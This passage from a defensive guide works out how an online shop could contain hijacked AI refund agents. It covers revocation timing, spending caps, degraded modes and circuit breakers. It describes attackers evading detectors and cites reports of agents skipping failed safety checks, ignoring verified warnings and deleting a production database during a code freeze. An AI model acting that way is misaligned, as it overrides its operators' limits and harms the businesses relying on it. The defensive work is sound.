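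The shop needs a separate calculation for its order database, where the harm is the exposure of customers' records. If each call reads one record, an attacker can read 40,800 of them in the 10 minutes before the revocation order and the 58 minutes for which the database still accepts the old token. An owner who would tolerate 1,000 exposed records has only 100 seconds in total, so the time left for revocation is negative. The shop can try to reclaim a refund, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access cannot recall information that somebody has already received.

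### When no revocation is fast enough

If the attacker turns every call into a $40 refund, the shop loses $400 a second and reaches $5,000 in 12.5 seconds. With the same 10 minutes for detection and decision, the formula gives a revocation time of −587.5 seconds, and the shop loses $240,000 before anyone gives the order. The alarm would probably go off sooner than in the middle case, since refunds would run at 50 times their usual rate, but no duty manager can read an alert, decide and act in 12.5 seconds. The shop needs protection in place beforehand, either a spending cap or a rule that staff approve certain refunds before the agents pay them.

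A simple cap on all refunds doesn't suit this shop. Legitimate refunds reach $5,000 every 625 seconds, so somebody would have to renew a $5,000 cap 138 times a day. A limit on the refund rate is more practical. At twice the normal rate, or $16 a second, $5,000 lasts a little over 5 minutes, up from 12.5 seconds but still too short for a 10-minute response.

Capping the refunds an attacker is most likely to want works better. Suppose one legitimate refund in 200 goes to a card other than the one the customer paid with. These refunds come to about $3,456 a day. A cap of $5,000 in any 24 hours would rarely affect honest customers and would limit this kind of theft to $5,000 a day even if nobody noticed it. The 24 hours should be a moving window, because a cap that resets at midnight would let an attacker take $10,000 within a few minutes. The cap doesn't stop an attacker who buys goods and persuades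 the agent to refund the same card.

All the agents must share the cap. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example in which a user authorises the purchase of one item, and two agents each buy one while staying within their own limits. If each of the shop's 20 agents had its own $5,000 cap, together they could pay out $100,000. The payment service also has to check the remaining amount and reserve the refund in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can both see that $40 is left and both pay it out.

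A limit can also appear to be in place without being enforced. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, reports this fault in its own software, even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It recommends asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit. If none would, nobody has checked that the limit works. The paper also describes an agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze in July 2025. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing enforced it.

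The size of the cap is a compromise because, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes, too small a budget makes an agent useless and too large a budget gives no protection. A hijacked agent can also use up the budget on purpose to block legitimate work. In the shop, an attacker could use up the day's $5,000 and leave honest customers with new cards waiting. The paper proposes passing requests that exceed the budget to the owner instead of refusing them, so these customers would wait for a member of staff.

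### Credentials limited by number of operations

An attacker who makes calls faster can do more harm before revocation takes effect. Parakhin's *The Bureaucracy of Speed* proposes to remove this advantage with credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations. The agent must then ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the operator has revoked the agent's rights.

Parakhin derives an upper limit on how many unauthorised operations can follow revocation under each of four methods. Here v is the number of operations the agent makes per unit of time.

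| Method | Upper limit | Values in the simulation | Unauthorised operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed revocation | v × network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Check on use | v × (network delay + time between checks) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Expiry | v × token lifetime | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | n | 50 | 50 |

An operation budget of n limits an agent to at most n operations after revocation. If the agent has used k operations when the issuer revokes its rights, it has n − k left. After using those, it must ask for a new credential, which it doesn't get. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed or the state of the network.

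The figures come from a simulation in which time advances in abstract ticks. One agent synchronises sales data at a constant 100 operations per tick, the issuer revokes the agent's credential at tick 0, and the run lasts 120 ticks. Parakhin ran each method ten times and got the same result for that method each time, because this scenario has no random element. The results match the formulas exactly, but this mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the simulation applies the same rules the formulas are derived from.

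Some of the settings also favour the budget. The "check on use" agent checks its rights only every 23 ticks, and a system that checked with the issuer at every call would allow far fewer operations. The 2,400 figure also assumes a network delay of 1 tick, but the paper's list of settings gives 5 for this scenario, which would raise the limit to 2,800. At 100 operations per tick, a budget of 50 lasts half a tick, while the expiring token lasts 60 ticks. That ratio accounts for all of the 120-fold improvement the paper reports, and a token that lasted half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations. Budgets do better when the attacker speeds up, because a budget of 50 would still allow only 50 operations at ten times the pace, while the half-tick token would allow 500.

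The benefit can disappear with slower agents. In another of Parakhin's simulations, with ten banking agents and a three-level chain of delegation, pushed revocation allowed 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 29.9 for expiry, 32.3 for the operation budget and 35.3 for periodic checks.

The shop's agents are slow in this sense. Each makes one call every two seconds, so a budget of 50 calls lasts 100 seconds, four times as long as the shop has. The 20 agents could cost the shop another $800 after the order, but it can tolerate only $200 more. A budget of 12 calls would reduce that $800 to $192. By Parakhin's estimate, about 8% of calls would then involve a renewal, compared with 2% for a budget of 50.

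The theorem covers only what happens after revocation. During the 10 minutes before the revocation order, the issuer renews every budget on request, and the shop's agents make 6,000 calls, just as they would with ordinary tokens. A spending cap that only a person can raise limits the harm in this period too.

The theorem also counts every operation equally, regardless of what it does. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the budget. In the shop, 20 agents with 12 calls each could pay 240 refunds, worth $9,600 in total. A single call that deletes the customer database fits within any budget. For payments, a budget in dollars makes more sense.

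A real system would also have to keep the count where the agent can't change it. In the published algorithm, the simulated agent holds its own counter and asks for renewal when the counter reaches zero, which a thief with a copied credential would have no reason to do. The receiving systems need to keep the count and share one total, or each will allow the full budget.

### How soon attackers use a stolen key

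Attackers often use a stolen key before its owner could plausibly know it was stolen. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers left decoy AWS keys on a server that resembled AI infrastructure, and recorded when visitors first read each key and first used it. The gap was between 30 and 105 seconds in six cases and 37 minutes in a seventh. According to the same article, AWS's activity log typically delivers events after 5 to 15 minutes. If the shop depended on that log for its alarms, an attacker taking $8 a second could take $7,200 before the first event arrived.

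For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put live AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use came 6 minutes after exposure, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. These delays include the time attackers needed to find the key. An older SANS Internet Storm Center diary also reports that strangers tested AWS keys within minutes of their appearance on GitHub. These are small experiments with keys left where attackers are known to search, so the delays may be longer for a key stolen from an agent's private configuration.

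Using a key isn't always harmful. Of the 139 uses by outsiders that Codatus recorded, 126 came from one operation that only checked whether the keys still worked, and just five calls explored the account. But serious harm can follow quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by an employee of the security company GitGuardian, describes one of the ARTEX intrusions that Microsoft reported. The attackers' agent began taking data from the victim's store of secrets five minutes after it started searching GitHub. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds.

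Rudgers (2026), in *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, describes attackers who found keys in a public storage bucket and gained full administrative control in under ten minutes. Such an attacker can create new credentials, so revoking the stolen key no longer ends the access. Revocation must therefore finish before the attacker gains administrative control, a deadline the formula leaves out. In the shop's timetable, revocation finishes after 10 minutes and 25 seconds, which meets the owner's $5,000 limit but would be too late against these attackers.

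Late revocation is still worth doing. CyberDesserts recorded attempts to use its keys at least 17 hours after taking the server down, and 38 of the 139 uses in the Codatus experiment came after the repository was private again. Many owners never revoke exposed keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services exposed on the web. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the ARTEX attackers' sign-ins from October 28 used leaked credentials that were still valid. Cloud providers offer some automatic protection, but owners should not count on its speed, since AWS restricted the keys in the Codatus experiment 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure.

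### Authorising containment in advance

The shop lost $960 in the 2 minutes the duty manager took, much more than it would lose in the 5 seconds a gateway takes. An organisation can remove most of this delay by deciding before an incident who may do what.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a November 30 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urges organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" and to rehearse their response to compromised identities and exposed credentials. The alert is about attackers who use AI agents, but a company whose own agents go wrong needs to act just as fast. Testing matters because an untested rule may block the wrong systems or fail to block any.

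The authority needed for an action should depend on how much harm it would do if it were a mistake and how easily staff could reverse it. The shop can let software hold a suspicious refund or briefly pause all refunds, because staff can release the money later. Revoking every agent's token is more disruptive, since somebody has to clear the agents' queues before giving them new credentials, but a trained person on duty should still be able to do it without asking anyone. Replacing a key that the warehouse also uses could stop deliveries, so a senior manager should normally approve that step, and there is usually time to ask once the refunds have stopped.

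AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft standard for AI agents, warns that an attacker who can activate a kill switch can shut down legitimate agents. It recommends extra authorisation, such as confirmation from a senior person. This is reasonable for a permanent step, such as revoking an agent's identity, which the draft makes irreversible, but it is too slow for a first response. The shop would do better to let junior staff or software impose a pause immediately, and require the senior person's confirmation for anything permanent. An attacker could still provoke a pause, but that would only delay some refunds.

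### False alarms and the cost of waiting

A pause has a cost when the alarm is false. Suppose that the shop stops all refunds for 30 minutes while staff investigate. This delays 360 refunds, and if each delay costs $1 in complaints and staff time, a false alarm costs $360. If the alarm is genuine, waiting 2 minutes to confirm it costs $960. With p as the chance that the alarm is genuine, pausing immediately is cheaper when

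p × $960 > (1 − p) × $360,

which is true when p is above about 27%. At $400 a second, the same 2 minutes cost $48,000, and the threshold drops below 1%.

One odd refund is rarely enough evidence to stop all refunds. If a detector wrongly flags one legitimate refund in 1,000, the shop gets about 17 false alarms a day. Pausing all refunds for 30 minutes after each alarm would block them for more than 8 hours a day. With one real attack a month, the attack's first flag would come among about 500 false ones. The software should hold the flagged refund and let the others through.

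Three flags within a minute are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. If false alarms are independent, three occur within a minute by chance about once every two years. In an attack at the agents' normal pace, a wrongful refund goes out every 5 seconds, so a detector that catches half of them raises three flags in about 30 seconds. An automatic pause at that point would keep the loss under $300. If every call were a refund, the third flag would come in less than a second, and a gateway that takes 5.2 seconds to respond would limit the loss to about $2,300.

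These figures are optimistic. False alarms tend to cluster, for example after a big sale or a software fault. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid triggering it by sending two wrongful refunds a minute, which would still take $5,000 in about an hour. Automatic pauses therefore supplement the spending cap but can't replace it.

The example also depends on the detector's error rates, which vendors don't always publish in full. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detection in agents that spend money, criticises fraud detection rates reported without false alarm rates. Some of the fraud it considers doesn't involve a hijacked agent, such as when a genuine seller delivers the service but charges 30% above the listed price. The payment systems it covers can't reverse a payment once it has settled. An operator using such a system should accept more false alarms, because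 staff can release a delayed payment later but can't recover a settled one.

### Fixed ceilings

An operator can adopt a fixed target instead of deriving one from the tolerable loss. The AEGIS draft requires a kill switch to take effect everywhere within 60 seconds of the command. For other revocations, the operator may choose any maximum time but must publish it. Artis's design figure is stricter, at under 30 seconds.

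Neither number fits the shop. With a 60-second revocation, the total loss is $5,280 in the middle case, and if every call is a refund, the loss during those 60 seconds alone is $24,000. For an agent that only looks up public delivery times, 60 seconds is probably stricter than necessary. Parakhin proposes a threshold based on speed, advising against time-limited credentials for agents that make more than about 10 operations a second. This has a similar weakness, since the harm an agent can do doesn't depend only on its speed, and even a slow agent may be able to empty an account.

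A fixed ceiling is more practical in some ways, because a customer can write 60 seconds into a supplier's contract and test it without estimating the harm per action. A derived target depends on several estimates, and a small error in one can change it a lot. If detection takes 9 minutes instead of 8, the shop's target falls from 25 seconds to −35, so even instant revocation would be too late. The shop should therefore calculate the target for a range of detection times and attack speeds, and treat any ceiling in a contract as the minimum standard it will accept from a supplier.

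Operators should also check when the time limit starts. In AEGIS, the 60 seconds start at the command, so they exclude detection and any wait for a senior person's confirmation. The draft also requires revocation to block every action that has not yet taken effect. This is hard to reconcile with the 60 seconds, because some checkpoints may still accept the old credential while the order spreads. For this interval, Zhu and Wang require a record of every action that a provider accepts after the issuer withdraws the authority and before the provider's own block takes effect. In the shop, staff could use that record to find the late refunds they need to check and perhaps reclaim.

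## Degraded modes and how the system enters them

When the shop blocks refunds, customers keep writing in at the same rate. The operator should decide in advance what the agents may still do, who takes over the rest, and how long that arrangement can last, because nobody will make these decisions well during an attack.

### The parts of a degraded mode

A usable definition of a degraded mode has seven parts. The table shows them for the mode in which the shop's agents need approval for refunds.

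| Part | In the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted tools | Agents look up orders and answer customers. They can prepare a refund but not pay it |
| Permitted inputs | Everything they normally read, including customers' messages |
| Need for approval | A member of staff approves each refund |
| Entry trigger | Three flagged refunds within a minute, or an order from the duty manager |
| Who may order it | Monitoring software, or any trained person on duty |
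| Longest duration | 4 hours, after which a senior manager must choose what happens next |
| Exit conditions | Staff have found the cause, and two people agree to restore refunds |

A maximum duration is easy to forget, but without one a stopgap can run until the staff are exhausted. The shop's maximum comes from the owner's limit of 4 hours without full service.

The idea is older than AI agents. From the 1980s, researchers working on intrusion-tolerant systems assumed that some attackers would get in and looked for designs that would keep working anyway. One such design scattered pieces of a file over several machines, so that an attacker who captured one machine learned little. In the 1990s, researchers on survivable systems, notably at Carnegie Mellon University, asked which services an organisation must keep running during an attack and which it can suspend.

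In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the actions a contingency plan covers now include orderly degradation, shutdown, manual fallback and special modes for systems under attack. The document also has a "safe mode" control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CP-12 Safe Mode*. The organisation defines in advance the conditions that trigger safe mode and the restrictions that apply in it, and either software or a person can switch it on. The control's examples include nuclear power plants and air traffic control.

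*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for agent systems, adds that the software should record when it is in a degraded mode so that nobody mistakes this for normal operation. Otherwise, a manager reading the shop's daily figures might think a sudden fall in refunds is good news.

### A ladder for the shop

The shop could define six modes. Each keeps the restrictions of the ones above it.

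| Mode | What the agents can do | What it contains | What it does not contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full service | Everything within the standing caps | Losses above the caps | Any harm below them |
| Refunds only with approval | Answer, look up orders, prepare refunds | Wrongful refunds that reviewers catch | Data leaks, other harmful changes, poisoned memory |
| Read-only | Answer and look up orders | Refunds and all changes to records | Data leaks |
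| No untrusted input | Answer questions that customers pick from menus | New prompt injections | Hostile text already in the shop's data |
| Scripted replies | Choose among fixed replies | Leaks and false promises in free text | Badly chosen replies, reads with a stolen token |
| Agents off, staff answering | Nothing | Everything the agents themselves do | Stolen tokens, queued jobs, notes that mislead staff |

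Requiring approval for some actions doesn't protect the others. An agent that can't pay a refund without approval may still be able to change a delivery address, which sends the attacker goods instead of money. Each approval must also apply to one exact action. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing clusters, a gateway holds the call and ties the approval, which expires if unused, to a hash of the tool and its arguments. Approving a $40 refund to one card therefore doesn't authorize a $400 refund to another.

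An agent with read-only access to customers' records can still leak them if it can write to strangers. An attacker only has to inject a message requesting somebody else's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that no single run of an agent should combine unrestricted reading with unrestricted sending. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, similarly warn against combining sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders and exposure to untrusted content in one agent. Help Net Security summarises their guidance in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

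The shop's agents need all three to do their job, but the shop can limit each conversation to the records of the customer who signed in. A leak would then mostly show customers their own information. Read-only mode also has to block writes to the agents' own memory, because a hijacked agent could otherwise leave notes there for later.

In the mode that removes untrusted input, customers choose an order and a problem from menus, and the agents open no attachments or web pages. This blocks the usual route for prompt injection, but it also removes much of the reason for using a language model. It doesn't protect against a poisoned note already in a customer's file, so the agents should not read free-text notes either.

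A hijacked model limited to scripted replies can no longer write a customer's address into a message, but it could still send information through its choice of reply. With 200 possible replies, seven choices are enough to encode a 16-digit card number. That attack is far-fetched, and the shop can rule it out by letting ordinary software pick the reply.

Some risks remain even after operators turn the agents off. For example, a false note saying that a buyer "has standing approval for refunds" can fool a tired employee as easily as an agent.

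The operator doesn't have to go through the degraded modes in order. If an attacker has stolen a token, limiting the chat window to a menu won't stop them from using it, so the operator should go straight to revoking credentials.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically moves an agent between five levels of tool access. The first step down removes destructive tools, the next removes network access, then program execution, and the last leaves the agent read-only. The system drops a level when it confirms an injection or when a judge model classifies an action as unsafe. It moves back up a level after a run of safe steps, five in the paper's example.

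Both rules would cause problems in the shop. A refund might well count as an ordinary write, so it would stay available until the last level. Each agent makes a call every two seconds, so a hijacked agent could regain a level by behaving well for 10 seconds.

Lin and colleagues tested the ladder together with their other defences on simulated tools. In one set-up, unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 29%. When the agent had persistent memory, attacks that planted false conversation history still caused unsafe behaviour about 56% of the time. The defences are a useful improvement, but an owner can't rely on them for payments.

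### Limits outside the agent

A degraded mode that exists only as an instruction in the agent's prompt offers little protection, because an attacker who can change what the agent does can also override the instruction. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control" and regard default-deny at the tool layer as the most critical design pattern for agent security. A policy engine at that layer refuses every call that no rule permits, even when the prompt is poisoned.

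Agents can ignore a restriction even without instructions from an attacker. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine, verifiable notice that a required safety check had failed. In 68 runs, the agents still planned to continue without the protection.

In the shop's read-only mode, the payment service or a gateway should therefore refuse refunds from the agents' credentials. Preparing a set of permissions for each mode in advance makes switching modes a single change.

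The agents can still check which mode they are in, so that they can tell customers about delays. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests storing the state of each automatic cutoff where every agent can read it. The shop must prevent agents from writing to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

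To test each mode, the team has a test agent attempt every forbidden call and checks that the receiving system refuses it. If the agent declines to attempt a call, the team hasn't learned whether the gateway would refuse it.

### Pausing, narrowing and other interruptions

An operator can do more than allow or refuse an agent's call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides runtime governance between one "plane" that evaluates what an agent proposes and four (network, identity, endpoint and data) that enforce the decision with existing tools such as firewalls and short-lived credentials.

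The judging plane can intervene at seven points in an agent's work: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, fills in the details of the call, commits the action, and receives the result, and when the system seals the log entry. Tallam defines six "interruption primitives" for it to use.

| Primitive | What happens | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | The agent waits for a condition or a time limit | A refund waits while software rechecks the agent's rights |
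| Escalate | A person or another authority decides | A reviewer approves or rejects the refund |
| Narrow | The agent carries on with fewer rights | The agent loses refunds but keeps order lookups |
| Modify | The system rewrites the action before it takes effect | The gateway sends the refund to the card the customer paid with |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, and the system decides again at a deadline | The refund waits for the warehouse to confirm the return |
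| Rollback | The system returns to an earlier state and offsets what has already happened | The shop restores the agent and reclaims the refund |

In these terms, the shop's approval mode narrows every agent's rights and escalates every refund. Modifying refunds so that they go to the original card is also useful. It blocks theft to unfamiliar cards without adding an approval delay, though honest customers whose original card has expired would need help from staff.

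Deferring a refund is safer than pausing it. A paused action resumes when its condition holds or its time runs out, so a refund that nobody has looked at could go through at the deadline unless a later check stops it. The list also has no plain refusal, which Tallam represents as a pause without end. In a real system, rejecting the call would be better, since somebody could release a waiting refund by mistake.

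Tallam considers the planning stage the most powerful place to intervene, but notes that most current agent software offers little access to it. An operator buying a product today will probably be able to control little beyond tool calls. Tallam measured decision times of a few microseconds in a prototype of the decision engine, which is more than fast enough for the shop. However, Tallam has not tested the full architecture with live agents.

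### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that cuts off a component automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. In AWS's example settings for each outside service an agent depends on, the breaker cuts off the service when half of all calls fail within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row, and tries it again every 30 seconds. In the meantime, the agent uses another tool, offers a reduced service or hands the task to a person.

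Breakers work well against faults. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) injected faults into a test system with six components. Failures spread to an average of 3.8 components without breakers and 0.4 with them.

A hijacked agent can do harm without causing any faults. In one minute, the shop's agents pay 12 wrongful refunds. All 12 succeed, so the payment service's error rate is zero and the breaker stays closed. Even if something else had opened the breaker, the automatic trial call 30 seconds later would succeed because the payment service was never broken, and refunds would resume. A breaker that opens for security reasons should therefore stay open until a person closes it.

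Paul and Nandy also examined 150 incidents in AI systems with several components. In about half, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. They conclude that circuit breakers must monitor output quality as well as error codes. Most of the incidents they describe are accidents, and an attacker trying to stay hidden may be harder to detect.

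For the shop, useful measurements include refunds to unfamiliar cards and refunds per customer. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each agent. For a customer-support agent, it suggests tracking outgoing emails and lookups across different customers. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the circuit breaker opens after the policy engine repeatedly refuses an agent's requests, which is a good sign that the agent is testing its limits.

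A rate measured over all actions can also miss abuse of a rare one. Lin and colleagues tighten their checks when more than 30% of an agent's last 20 actions break a rule. Only 2% of the shop's calls are refunds, so if every refund were fraudulent and flagged, and nothing else were, the rate would average 2% and would almost certainly not trigger the tighter checks. The shop should count suspicious refunds on their own, as the rule of three flags within a minute does.

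Baselines take time to build. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, and the agents run with untuned rules in the meantime. AWS favours baselines that adapt to normal variation, but a patient attacker could probably increase the theft a little each week until it looked normal. Fixed thresholds don't solve this. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* warns that they either go off too often or miss gradual change. The shop still needs the spending cap, whichever alarm it chooses.

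AWS's order of containment doesn't suit the shop either. AWS's procedure first saves a copy of the agent's memory, sessions and pending work, then denies the agent all access, then tells dependent systems to switch to their fallbacks. The shop had 25 seconds left for revocation, so if the copy takes 30 seconds, the shop misses its limit before it denies any access. It should block refunds first, which destroys no evidence, and then make the copy.

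Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that circuit breakers suit accidents, because the trouble ends once the connection is broken, whereas an adversary adapts, so responders need measures they can tighten step by step. The paper concerns catastrophes in which governments might shut down power networks, but the distinction also applies to a shop. If an attacker turns from refunds to customer data, a breaker on refunds won't stop the new attack, and somebody has to move the agents to a more restricted mode. With payments, though, starting with a mild measure would be a mistake, because at $400 a second the shop can't afford to find out whether it works.

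### Staffing the fallback

The approval mode needs enough human reviewers to keep up with the agents, which pay 0.2 refunds a second, or 720 an hour. If each refund takes one minute to review, the shop needs 12 reviewers working without breaks.

In practice, 12 reviewers are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. With 14, each reviewer is busy about 86% of the time. Covering a whole day in three shifts takes 42 people, plus extra staff to cover illness and holidays.

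NIST advises organisations to allow for degraded operation when they plan capacity. Suppose the shop can find only six reviewers. They handle 360 of the 720 refunds that arrive each hour, so the queue grows by 360 an hour. After 3 hours, the longest outage that the shop's RTO allows, 1,080 refunds are waiting, and the reviewers need another 3 hours to clear them even if the agents handle all new ones. The total is 6 hours, which exceeds the limit of 4. To meet that limit with six reviewers, the shop has to bring the agents back within 2 hours.

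The shop could review only the refunds that match the attack. If the alarm was about refunds to unfamiliar cards, and one legitimate refund in 200 goes to such a card, staff would normally have fewer than four an hour to check. One person can do that alongside other work. But this review would miss an attacker who buys goods and gets the money back on the same card, so it is reasonable only when staff understand the attack fairly well.

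Reviewers also make mistakes. If every refund request is fraudulent, requests arrive at the usual pace, and reviewers miss one in ten, the shop still loses $0.80 a second, or $5,000 in about 1 hour and 44 minutes. Reviewers should see the order record straight from the database, because a hijacked agent's explanation of why the customer deserves a refund is part of the attack.

An attacker could also swamp the reviewers. If every call became a refund request, 36,000 would arrive each hour, enough work for 600 people. The gateway therefore has to limit how many requests one customer or agent can put in the queue.

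Turning the agents off completely requires far more staff. If a conversation takes an agent 20 calls and a person 5 minutes, the shop has 1,800 conversations an hour and needs at least 150 people to answer them. Few companies that have moved this work to agents will have 150 trained people available. For most, the last mode means answering urgent cases and asking everyone else to wait, so the plan should define which cases are urgent.

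### Failing closed or keeping the service up

A system fails closed when it refuses unchecked actions and fails open when it lets them through. Tallam's architecture fails closed if any plane that must confirm an action cannot do so. Tallam traces this rule to "fail-safe defaults", one of the security principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 list.

AWS's operational advice is to have agents recover without human help and reduce their service instead of failing completely, while its security advice is to cut off a suspicious agent within minutes. Each is sensible for the kind of failure it addresses, but in the first minutes an operator often can't tell a fault from an attack. NIST asks organisations to consider whether keeping a service going conflicts with disabling it automatically, and leaves the choice to them.

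Stopping an agent can itself do harm. An agent that stops halfway may have cancelled a customer's order without refunding it. If the shop's agents also hold back parcels that contain a recalled heater, those parcels will ship when the agents are off and nobody has been assigned to the task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests that a support assistant might give limited answers where a safety-critical controller would halt, but halting a controller is safe only if the machine it controls, unlike a ventilator, is safe without it. At the scale Gruetzemacher considers, cutting the power to contain an AI system could also cut off life support.

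The choice is easier to make one function at a time. The operator compares the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a missed one, and asks whether staff can reverse either. Holds on recalled heaters should continue whenever possible, because a parcel delayed by mistake does little harm. Access to other customers' records should fail closed, because nobody can undo a leak.

Refunds are less clear-cut. A delayed refund costs the shop about $1 and a wrongful one costs $40. If the fraud check fails, paying refunds without it is cheaper as long as fewer than one in 41 is wrongful, which is surely true on an ordinary day. But an attacker who knows that the shop fails open has a reason to break the fraud check. The shop could compromise by paying up to $500 in unchecked refunds during an outage, enough for about a minute at the normal rate, and then failing closed.

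*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies produced and CISA (2026) announced on May 1, argues that an agent's autonomy magnifies any flaw in its design or supervision, and that the risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as organisations give agents more authority. It describes security practices and evaluation methods as still immature, and therefore advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

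The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and also to keep some functions running when others fail. An agent can do both if it stops only the uncertain action. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It is unclear whether a $40 refund counts as low-risk or high-impact, because each one is small but together they total about $690,000 a day. On a strict reading, the shop would stay in its approval mode permanently and pay for the reviewers.

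The guidance includes no estimate of the downsides of such caution, and it is based more on the agencies' judgement than on measurements. Such caution is still a good default for an owner who doesn't know how often the agents go wrong. An owner with a tested spending cap and a rehearsed fallback has a better case for letting agents pay small refunds on their own.

### Provoking a shutdown

Anyone who knows what triggers a degraded mode can try to trigger it. A rival or an extortionist could send the shop messages that look like prompt injections just to make it stop paying refunds. Each 30-minute pause costs the shop $360, so keeping refunds paused for 24 hours would cost it $17,280, more than three times the $5,000 in wrongful refunds that the owner will tolerate.

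Automatic responses triggered by suspicion alone are the easiest to exploit. In Lin and colleagues' system, an agent loses a level of access each time the judge model flags an action as unsafe, so four flags close together can leave it read-only. That may be acceptable for one agent in one conversation. But if the shop used the same rule to lower access for all 20 agents at once, a single troublesome customer could restrict the service for everyone.

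The shop should therefore start by pausing the smallest unit that contains the harm, such as one conversation or one customer's refunds, and stop all refunds only when suspicious ones come from several customers. An attacker with many accounts can still imitate a wider attack. After a second pause in one day, switching to staff approval is probably better than continuing to pause, because refunds then continue, though slowly, and the attacker gains less from each new alarm.

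### Forcing a weaker fallback

An attacker may also want the service to continue, but by a less protected route. Ma and colleagues studied what agents do when a safety step fails, such as backing up a file before changing it or running a scan before an upload. In their model, the attacker can't alter the agent's instructions and can only make the protective service fail temporarily. The agent then looks for another way to finish the job and may skip the protection.

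The study included 756 tests with seven models. When the fault hit the protective step, agents continued without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally (16%). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 (4%). In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

Ordinary errors can have a similar effect. *RATION* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, reports tests of GPT-5.4 on web tasks. The agent acted unsafely in 10 of 12 tasks when the researchers made the target page return a "not found" error, and in 2 of 18 when the site returned a message to slow down. The unsafe behaviour included searching more widely through the web or the local machine for another way to finish. Nobody had told the agent to misbehave, though the samples are small.

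Ma and colleagues propose attaching the security requirement to the effect rather than to the route the agent takes to reach it. Whichever tool the agent chooses, the system checks just before the upload whether a valid scan of that exact file exists. A separate experiment recorded 97 violations in runs without this enforcement and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Some models also completed more tasks when they were helped to find a permitted alternative than when they were only blocked. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues count stopping as the correct outcome.

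Operators can create the same weakness by switching to another model when the main one is unavailable. AWS recommends this, and its example of a backup is a smaller, older model. That model may be easier to manipulate, and an attacker who can overload the main model can choose which of the two handles their requests. AWS wants users to know when quality has dropped, but telling them doesn't limit what the weaker model can do.

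In the shop, a backup model should start with fewer rights than the one it replaces. It can answer questions about deliveries and prepare refunds for staff to approve. The team should test it separately for prompt injection, since good results for the main model are only weak evidence that the backup will resist such attacks.

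## How much data an agent system can lose

While the shop runs in a degraded mode, its staff have to find saved data from before the compromise and decide how much recent work to lose by restoring it. The owner accepts losing 6 hours of records. That target suits orders and refunds, but the agents also depend on other data that changes at a different pace, and losing it causes different damage.

### What there is to lose

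*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* counts a file as part of an agent's state if changing it can affect what the agent does later, and sorts these files into memory, instructions and configuration. Ding and colleagues add learned skills, task lists and audit records. With business records, work files and the model, the shop has eight kinds of state to protect. The RPOs in the table are suggestions for this shop.

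| State | If the shop loses it | If an attacker alters it | Suggested RPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business records | Staff can't see what customers bought or got back | Agents pay refunds on false facts | 6 hours |
| Long-term memory | Agents forget customers' preferences and past promises | A false note keeps producing refunds | 24 hours |
| Instructions and configuration | Agents follow an outdated refund policy | Every agent may misbehave from its next start | No loss, since the shop can save every change |
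| Learned skills | Agents have to work out procedures again | Agents repeat a harmful procedure | The last tested version |
| Work files | Agents redo drafts and reports | Errors spread to whatever uses the files | 24 hours |
| Task queues | Promised refunds never go out | Hostile jobs run later | A few minutes |
| Logs | Staff can't tell when the attack began | Staff choose a poisoned backup | A few seconds |
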